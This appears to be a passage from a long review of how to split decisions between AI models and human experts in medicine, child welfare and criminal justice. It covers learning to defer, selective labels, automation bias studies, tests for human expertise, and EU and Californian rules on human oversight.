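3. Give each case that remains the expert's decision as its label, and give every other case its recorded outcome.
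4. Train a new model on these mixed labels.

The second step matters because organisations rarely assign cases at random. If one pharmacist at the clinic handles all the weekend requests and refuses every request for sleeping pills, a model could predict those refusals with near certainty, even though they reflect one person's habit.

The method also helps with selective labels. When experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes to learn from, so the method uses the refusals as labels. This is useful only if the experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that no one can confirm that from the archive.

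The researchers tested the method on 46,544 calls made to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Hotline workers decide which calls a social worker should investigate. The county later gave them a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Removal is a serious and reliably recorded event, but many children at risk need a different kind of help. The researchers therefore also looked at whether the investigator judged the allegation well founded and whether the family was offered services. They used both facts only to test the models, not to train them.

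The test took the calls that workers had sent for investigation and compared the ones each model ranked highest. A model trained only on removals was best at finding children whom the authorities later removed, but it failed to prioritise other families who needed help. A model trained only on workers' decisions had the opposite weakness. The model trained on mixed labels was about as good as the removal-only model at predicting removals, and it found considerably more of the well-founded allegations and of the families offered services.

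This is good evidence that the hotline workers noticed risks that the county's target leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the mixed model finds the children most at risk, because social workers judge whether an allegation is well founded and agencies decide whether to offer services. The researchers could also measure these results only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate. The researchers checked whether the method would send more Black families to investigators and found little change. Black children were involved in 50.0% of the calls that the mixed model ranked in the top 25% of all calls, compared with 48.8% for the model trained on removals.

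The researchers used simulations to test what happens when experts are wrong. They took real emergency-department records but invented the rule for who needed priority, so they knew the right answer in every case. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In one simulation, experts were very accurate with most patients but wrongly turned away 72% of one group. A model that copied the experts scored 0.432, a model trained on outcomes scored 0.796, and the mixed model scored 0.860. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that experts are almost always right about the other patients.

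The method also worked when the experts turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because decisions with that many exceptions didn't count as consistent. But when every expert turned away every woman, the mixed model scored 0.602, far below the 0.795 of the model trained on outcomes. The compromise therefore fails when all the experts make the same mistake every time, which is the kind of mistake that most worries critics of copying. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend the method only as an aid to human decisions, and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether the experts' consistency reflects knowledge.

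### Testing against an answer the reviewer didn't supply

Even developers who train a model on experts' decisions can test it against a better standard than those decisions. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor checking the images first. At ten American primary care sites, the trial enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy.

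Staff at the sites took the photographs for the software. Trained photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each patient's eyes and scanned the retina's layers. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results, and its grades were the reference standard. These were still human grades, but the graders had much better images than the software and used a severity scale that earlier long-term research had linked to loss of sight.

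Among the 819 people with complete results, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. It still missed about one in eight people with the disease. The trial revealed this miss rate before the FDA authorised the system in 2018, whereas a comparison with local doctors looking at the same photographs could have left out any disease that the photographs didn't show.

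Breast screening allows a stricter check because missed cancers are often discovered later. Interval cancers are those that cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis. Counting them doesn't depend on a radiologist's reading, though the count overstates radiologists' mistakes because some of these cancers grow after the screening or are invisible on a mammogram.

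The choice of test cases can change how good a model looks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update made the program better at flagging only the cancers that screening had already caught.

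The MASAI trial in Sweden tested Transpara in a working screening programme, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, one radiologist read mammograms that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, with suspicious areas marked by Transpara to help them. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial tested a way of allocating radiologists' work and can't show what would happen if Transpara cleared women by itself.

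*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance, so the analysis could only rule out a clear loss in detection. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then published the interval cancer results in *The Lancet*, after following the women for two years. The table combines these results with the detection rates for the full trial.

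| | Standard reading | Reading with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the program, but chance could explain that difference. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. The trial met its goal of showing that the new arrangement was not more than 20% worse.

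The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of the extra ones would never have caused harm. With the program, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds will give better evidence, because cancers caught early in one round should be missing from the next.

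Emergency medicine offers a quicker but weaker check, since a patient's diagnosis often becomes clearer within days. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them. For more than 80% of the lists, they said they couldn't tell whether the writer was a person or the model.

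At arrival, the model's list included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. The gap was narrower by admission, when the model scored 79.7% and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different figures. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives them as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. OpenAI had released the model, o1, in December 2024, more than a year earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

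The sample is small, and the model's lead over the better physician at arrival comes to nine patients. The physicians also worked only from written records, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so they lost what they would have learned by examining the patient. A diagnosis is also only part of the decision. Brodeur told eWeek (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*) that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Measuring that harm would require following patients whose doctors had acted on the model's advice, which is why the study's researchers call for trials in real care.

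## The case for automating only some of the cases

Most comparisons of models with experts so far report averages, which can hide which cases each gets wrong. In the emergency-department study, o1 named the right diagnosis more often than either physician, but a hospital choosing between them would also want to know whether the physicians were right about the patients o1 got wrong. Raghu and colleagues argue against asking only whether a model should replace the reviewer. A model can also estimate how likely it is to be wrong on a given case, so an organisation can give it some cases and leave the rest to people.

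An organisation could divide the work this way whether it trained its model on experts' decisions or on outcomes. But to divide the work well, it has to know where the model and the reviewer each make mistakes, and it can't learn that from one reviewer's decisions.

### Dividing the cases

Raghu and colleagues treat the division as an optimisation problem. For each case x, g(x) is the model's error and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort. A unit could be one doctor's reading of an image, or a fixed amount of a doctor's time. The organisation has a budget of B units. It chooses a set S of cases for the model alone, and a number of units kₓ to spend on each case in the remaining set T, so as to minimise

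Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T,

as long as the kₓ add up to no more than B. Full automation is the special case in which S contains everything, and ordinary human review is the one in which T does.

To get a workable method, the researchers give the same effort to every case that people handle. They then give each case a triage score, f − g, which is the human error at that level of effort minus the model's error. The model takes the cases with the highest scores. They try giving the model different shares of the cases, from none to all, and keep the share that produces the fewest errors.

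Suppose the clinic's 1,000 requests fall into three groups. The table gives the error rate for each way of deciding them, with the number of errors in brackets.

| Group | Requests | Model | One pharmacist | Two pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.5% (3) | 2% (12) | 1% (6) |
| Medium | 300 | 5% (15) | 8% (24) | 4% (12) |
| Hard | 100 | 30% (30) | 20% (20) | 14% (14) |
| All | 1,000 | 4.8% (48) | 5.6% (56) | 3.2% (32) |

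If either the model or one pharmacist had to decide every request, the clinic should choose the model, which makes 48 errors instead of 56. But the triage score for a hard request is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the pharmacist should decide the hard requests. Splitting the work this way reduces the total to 38 errors.

Dividing the requests this way also saves the pharmacist 900 of the 1,000 readings. If the clinic uses 100 of those to have a second pharmacist read each hard request, the total falls to 32 errors. Two pharmacists reading every request would also make 32 errors, but they would need 2,000 readings instead of 200.

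Two pharmacists would also make fewer errors than the model on the medium requests, with an error rate of 4% compared with 5%. Giving them those requests as well would reduce the total to 29 errors, but it would take 600 more readings to prevent three errors, and the clinic might reasonably decline. The clinic would also want to count a dangerous approval as worse than a needless delay, which this tally doesn't do.

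Some organisations will consider a machine's error worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the model's errors by a weight, λ. If λ is 2 and one pharmacist reads each case, the model's 5% error on medium requests counts as 10%, which is more than the pharmacist's 8%, so those requests go to the pharmacist. The easy requests stay with the model until λ exceeds 4. If the model made no errors on the easy requests, they would stay with it however large λ became.

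### How much a model can take

Raghu and colleagues tested the framework on photographs of the retina, used to decide whether a patient with diabetes needed to see a specialist. They measured errors against an adjudicated grade for each image. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images, and the model was wrong on about 4% when it decided every image. Dividing the images between the doctors and the model reduced the error to about 3.5%. Doctors were more likely than the model to be right on only about 5% of the images, so part of the gain came from collecting several doctors' opinions on the images the model didn't decide.

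The researchers also looked for images that the model could decide without error. When they ordered the images by the model's uncertainty, it made no errors on the 35% it was most certain about. They then trained two more networks, one to predict doctors' errors and the other to predict the model's, and the error-free share rose to 44%.

These shares are somewhat optimistic. The researchers could see where the errors began, but a hospital would have to set its cut-off in advance. Even if a sample of 800 images contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,000 mistakes in a million patients. And the network that predicted doctors' errors learned from images on which doctors disagreed, so it would have rated an image as easy if they all misread it in the same way.

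The retinal result dates from 2019, and later work suggests that the share of cases a model can decide varies widely between fields. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) tests methods that leave a case undecided when deciding it would risk exceeding a limit on errors. One test used the records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Among the people who received a decision, the methods could misclassify up to 20% of those who reoffended and up to 20% of those who did not. Even with this loose limit, the three methods designed to respect it left between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases undecided, so a court using them would have to decide nearly every case itself. The underlying model used only a person's age, number of earlier offences and existing risk score, and a fuller record might have allowed more decisions.

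### Training the model together with the handover rule

Raghu and colleagues took a finished diagnostic model and then worked out which images to give it. Learning to defer instead takes the human's abilities into account during training. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras and colleagues, contrasts it with an older method called rejection learning, in which a model passes on the cases it is unsure about, no matter who will receive them. In learning to defer, the quantity to minimise is the error of the whole system. If s is 1 when the model hands a case over and 0 when it decides the case itself, each case contributes

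(1 − s) × the model's error + s × the reviewer's error.

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right about a request and the pharmacist has a 70% chance. Rejection learning might pass the request to the pharmacist because 80% is low, while learning to defer would leave it with the model. If the model's chance were 95% and the pharmacist's 99%, learning to defer would pass it to the pharmacist, provided the pharmacist had time.

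Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the handover rule together. The model can then concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak, because its mistakes on the cases it hands over don't affect the outcome. If the clinic's pharmacist almost never errs on patients with kidney disease, the model doesn't need to learn much about them. Its accuracy across all requests might fall while the combined accuracy of model and pharmacist rises. Testing the model's agreement with experts on every case would therefore penalise it for mistakes on cases it would hand over.

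The number of wrong decisions is difficult to minimise directly, because a small adjustment to a model usually changes no decisions and so doesn't show how to improve it. Researchers minimise a smoother quantity instead. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one that leads to the same solution as the real target if there is enough data.

In tests on chest X-rays, one of several tasks, the combined system was 8% better at detecting an enlarged heart than either the model or the expert alone, according to MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*. But the experts were simulated, and Sontag said the system would need some training on each new expert's strengths and weaknesses. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) adds that such methods need many cases labelled by every expert, and costly retraining when the staff change. Both would be difficult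 for a hospital where pharmacists rotate every few months.

A variant that requires less training leaves the model as it is and trains only the handover rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this the two-stage approach. It suits medicine because a hospital often buys its diagnostic software and may have no legal right to alter it.

### Deferral in medical imaging

CoDoC, a system built mainly by researchers at Google and DeepMind, automates only some cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, fit it to past cases for which they had the diagnostic software's confidence score, the clinician's decision, and the truth, such as a biopsy result. CoDoC estimates how often the software and the clinician are right at each score, then finds the range of scores in which the clinician does better. When a new case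 falls in that range, a clinician reads it without the software's help.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, using biopsies over the following 39 months to establish who had cancer. Ordinary British practice, with two readers and a third opinion if needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC decided which mammograms went through that process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Google DeepMind (2023) announced a 25% cut in false positives, although these specificities imply a cut of about 20%.

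The gains were less reliable for tuberculosis. The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh, and it improved on three. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether a different rule could have helped, the researchers trained one on the test cases themselves, answers included, but it barely improved on the software alone. Deferral helps only if people are right about enough of the cases the software gets wrong, and if the score shows which cases those are. As models improve, fewer tasks may meet the first condition.

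CoDoC's evaluation used decisions clinicians had already made in ordinary work, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The results therefore assume that a radiologist who received only the deferred mammograms would read each one as well as before.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Up to ten radiologists had read each X-ray, both with and without AI assistance. The researchers pooled these readings because no single radiologist had read enough images to train a rule on. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance 92.3%. A standard rule for choosing between the AI and the unassisted radiologists was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

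Sun and colleagues then added a third option, in which a radiologist decides after seeing the AI's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of the decisions. But a rule based only on the disease in question, ignoring the image and the AI's confidence, did equally well. On this small dataset, the gain seems to have come from learning which option was best for each disease, and a hospital could write those choices down as a standing instruction. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar pattern in liver scarring, where radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early disease. Dividing the work cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

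### Misplaced confidence

A deferral rule that relies on the model's confidence fails when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 may not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. Developers can correct this for familiar cases by checking how often past predictions with a score of 0.9 were right and adjusting the scores to match.

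They can't make that correction for kinds of cases missing from the past data. If a newly approved drug resembles an older, safer one on paper, the clinic's model may give a dangerous request a low risk score, and the pharmacist will never see it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which reviews research on medical models that read both images and text, reports that these models rarely abstain where it matters clinically, and that how often a model abstains is almost unrelated to its accuracy.

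Supporters of deferral can reply that the model's confidence needn't be the only trigger for handing over a case. The clinic could send every request for a drug approved in the past year to the pharmacist, whatever the model's score. An organisation can also refit its handover rule to local data. Dvijotham and colleagues trained their mammogram software on British and American data, but its accuracy fell on women from an American screening centre outside those data. They refitted their handover rule, CoDoC, on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers, and the software and the American radiologists together then did better than either alone. They also report improvements after refitting on as few as 40 local cases. But both remedies depend on someone noticing that the cases have changed, and refitting also requires waiting for biopsies or other outcomes.

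### Reviewers who see only the deferred cases

In Raghu and colleagues' framework, human error depends on the case and the effort spent on it, but not on what else the reviewer has seen that day. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Too Much of the Same* (2026). They tested three deferral methods, including one from Raghu and colleagues, on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up only 3.2% of the training images. When the methods sent reviewers about a tenth of all cases, those included between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. The rarer class would therefore make up a much larger share of reviewers' cases than they were used to.

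To test whether the mix of cases affects accuracy, the researchers asked 226 people online to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. The photographs all came from the same pool, but 90% were smooth for some people, 50% for others, and 10% for the rest. People recognised smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were. The pattern was the same for galaxies that were not smooth, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most.

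This is the opposite of what happens to airport screeners, who tend to miss weapons because weapons are rare. People probably expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. When they switched after such a run, they were more often wrong. If pharmacists behaved this way and a clinic's model deferred mostly bad requests to them, they might approve some only because they had refused so many in a row.

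The participants were not experts, and nobody told them what mix of cases to expect or whether their answers were right. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be unbalanced. A clinic could also add some routine requests to the pharmacist's pile, though reviewing them would use up some of the time saved.

*OmniMed-Jev* cites more direct evidence from medicine, a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues. In the study, clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. A hospital could hide the abstention, but a radiologist who receives only deferred scans will know that the model abstained on them. Sun and colleagues propose showing the model's suggestion, but this risks automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

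Deferred cases also have to wait for someone to read them. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that the classic methods assume an immediate human review at a fixed cost. If the clinic's model defers 120 requests a day and the pharmacist can read 100, the queue grows by 20 a day and patients with valid requests run out of medicine. The paper's solution is to account for the length of the queue when deciding what to defer, so on a busy day the model would decide some requests that it would have deferred on a quiet one.

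### Correcting one decision when places are limited

At the clinic, approving one patient's renewal doesn't take the drug away from anyone else. But when reviewers hand out a limited number of places, a correct human decision can make the overall result worse. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes simulations based on Adult Redeploy Illinois, which offers treatment and supervision in the community instead of prison. An algorithm gives each candidate a priority score, which weighs the savings from avoiding prison against the cost of the programme and of any new offence. In the simulations, human reviewers check some of the algorithm's decisions.

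Suppose a programme has one place, to be given only to someone whose admission would save the public at least $40,000. The algorithm estimates savings of $60,000, $50,000 and $45,000 for three candidates, but the true savings would be $30,000, $10,000 and $50,000. Without review, the first candidate gets the place and the public saves $30,000. If a reviewer checks only the first file, they correctly reject that candidate, but the place goes to the second and the saving falls to $10,000. The third candidate doesn't get the place, and the public doesn't save $50,000, unless the reviewer also checks the second file.

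*Admission Decisions under Imperfect Classification* (2025), the study by Zhang, Shi and Ward behind the report, found in simulations that human review improved decisions on average, but that costs didn't fall steadily as the researchers added more review. The simulated reviewers were always right, unlike real ones.

The researchers propose focusing human review where it helped most, on candidates near the line between admission and refusal, where the algorithm was least certain. Chicago Booth reports that automation works best when a programme has either very few places or plenty, because the line is clearer in those cases, and that human judgment is most valuable in between. A programme in that middle range would do better to have its reviewers compare all the candidates near the line with one another than check a few of the algorithm's choices one at a time.

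## The case for keeping a human decision on every case

In the first three approaches, a model decides at least some cases by itself. The fourth view is that a person should decide every case, with or without a model's help. Its supporters argue that the expert sees things that aren't in the record. The clinic's pharmacist may learn from a phone call that a patient has been taking twice the prescribed dose. An expert doing a routine review may also notice a problem nobody asked about. A pharmacist who opens a file to check for drug interactions might see that the patient hasn't had a blood test for three years. Supporters also want a person to be accountable for the decision. If a renewal injures a patient, a licensing board can question the pharmacist and take away their licence, which it can't do to a model.

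In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) set out its current position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, which lists five responsibilities that should stay with physicians however their daily tasks change. They include keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment and guiding the use of technology. The AMA holds physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, and argues that technology alone can't provide accountability.

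The framework in the AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* doesn't require a human decision on every case. The AMA states that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and it expects physicians to help decide which work technology can safely support. It describes the framework as a foundation for later work that doesn't prescribe how to carry that work out.

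The AMA is stricter about insurance. At its June 2026 annual meeting, it adopted a policy against replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions. Its chief executive, John Whyte, is also stricter about patient care than the framework. He told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that as things stand "physicians have to be in the loop".

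An association of doctors has an interest in keeping work for doctors. But researchers can test its claim that experts know things the record omits.

### Testing whether experts add information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether an expert uses information beyond the recorded facts. Comparing the expert's accuracy with a model's isn't enough, because an expert with extra information may still be less accurate than the model if they use the recorded facts badly.

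In their notation, X is the record, Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the expert's decision. The expert may also know something, U, that is missing from the record. The test starts by assuming that the expert adds nothing:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that for cases with the same record, the expert's decision gives no further help in predicting the outcome. The researchers then look for evidence against that assumption:

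1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count how many of the expert's decisions in these pairs turned out to be wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made on the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones, with ties broken at random.

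Suppose two patients with identical records arrive at an emergency department. The doctor admits one, who soon needs urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who stays well. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. One such pair could be luck, but if swapping would usually make the decisions worse across many pairs, the doctors must be telling patients apart by something that isn't in the record.

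Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. To help with this decision, hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted admission as the correct decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was discharged and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

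| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was much more accurate than the physicians, but whether it was better depends on how much worse it is to send home a patient in danger than to admit one unnecessarily. Per 1,000 patients, admitting only those with a score above 2 would have kept about 130 more people out of hospital than the physicians did. It would also have sent home about eight more who went on to have one of the bad outcomes.

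The swap test nevertheless found that the physicians used information the score didn't include. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference to the number of errors, because the patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have increased errors in 42 of the other 44 pairs and reduced them in two. If the physicians had chosen at random within these pairs, a result this much in their favour would occur less than once in a billion tries.

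The physicians could add information and still have low accuracy because they cautiously admitted most patients, including many who turned out not to need admission. The swap test depends only on which of two apparently identical patients the doctor sent home, not on how cautious the doctor was overall. A doctor might have considered, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and the record may not mention them if the patient has rarely seen a doctor, but the doctor can ask.

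This is evidence that C in the lens model equation, the value of the expert's departures from the recorded facts, can be well above zero when the expert meets the patient. C was 0.08 for Goldberg's psychologists, who saw only the 11 test scores.

However, this result shows only that no model limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. A current language model could read the whole record, including any mention of blood thinners in a nurse's notes. The test would be hard to repeat for such a model, because almost no two full records are alike. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for admission affecting the outcome, which could happen if doctors perform more procedures on patients who are already admitted. They are less worried about selective labels, because a different specialist decides on the procedure and the data include patients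 who were discharged and came back.

A clear result in the experts' favour is a reason to use what they know, but that doesn't always require leaving the decision to them. A hospital could have a nurse ask every patient about blood thinners and enter the answer for a model to use. This works only for facts somebody thought to ask about in advance, so the case for a human decision is strongest when the useful detail differs from case to case. Alur and colleagues conclude that experts should work with an algorithm. They also warn against automating a task just because the test finds no expertise, since there may be other reasons to want a human decision.

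### What the law requires of the human

Several laws already require some human involvement, but their requirements differ widely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with such rules, and describes the EU's rules as more specific.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, law enforcement and medicine. Under the current text of *Article 14* (European Commission), developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system.

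Article 14 therefore gives someone the power to intervene, but it generally doesn't require anyone to decide each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

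These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

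Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Under the first two, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, but a human may then look only at the cases in which somebody complains.

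An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that their involvement must be more than token. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a reviewer model's prediction could count as an automated decision even when a person signs off on it.

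Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal. EDRi had opposed the proposal as a weakening of the article. According to the law firm Noerr, the Commission and the member states still disagreed substantially on the wider package in June 2026.

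California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring a human decision on each case. It covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

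Its explicit ban on decisions by software covers only decisions against the patient. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong denial can leave someone without treatment. At the invented clinic, the most dangerous error is a wrong approval. A rule modelled on that ban would protect patients there from needless delays, but it would not protect the ten who get a drug they shouldn't have.

### When the human only endorses the model

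All these laws assume that a person can catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable on the grounds that a person is supposedly checking them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto that person. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the evidence.

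Green's second point challenges the argument from accountability. If the clinic gives its pharmacist ten seconds to confirm each of the model's approvals, the pharmacist will be answerable for errors they had no real chance of catching. The patient can blame the pharmacist, but the managers who set the time limit escape scrutiny.

Experiments on experts support part of his first point. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to spend about eight hours each marking the medical terms in patients' notes and matching each term to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. For some terms, software suggested ten possible labels after the clinician had selected the words. For others, it had already marked the words and filled in a label, which the clinician could accept, change or reject. The researchers varied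 how good this help was.

The clinicians handled the suggested labels fairly well. When none of the ten fitted, they usually noticed and searched for a better one, but they accepted poor labels when they had good reason to expect the right one to be on the list. When the software had already marked up the notes, they still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly less willing to remove marks that shouldn't have been there and added fewer of their own. The more skilled clinicians were no less prone to these lapses. In exit surveys, the clinicians said they had been thorough.

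The fall in initiative is a particular problem for anyone who values routine review as a chance to notice other problems. A pharmacist who receives a file already marked "approve: no interactions found" might well catch an error about interactions but never think to check the date of the last blood test. However, the clinicians in the study were preparing research data, and might take more care when a patient's treatment depends on the result.

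*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether radiologists would follow wrong advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested grades that they said came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

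Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. No one graded the images without a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, and they might doubt real software less if it is nearly always right.

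*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that gave 44 physicians six written cases, along with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice had no inserted errors. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as in Article 14, may not be enough.

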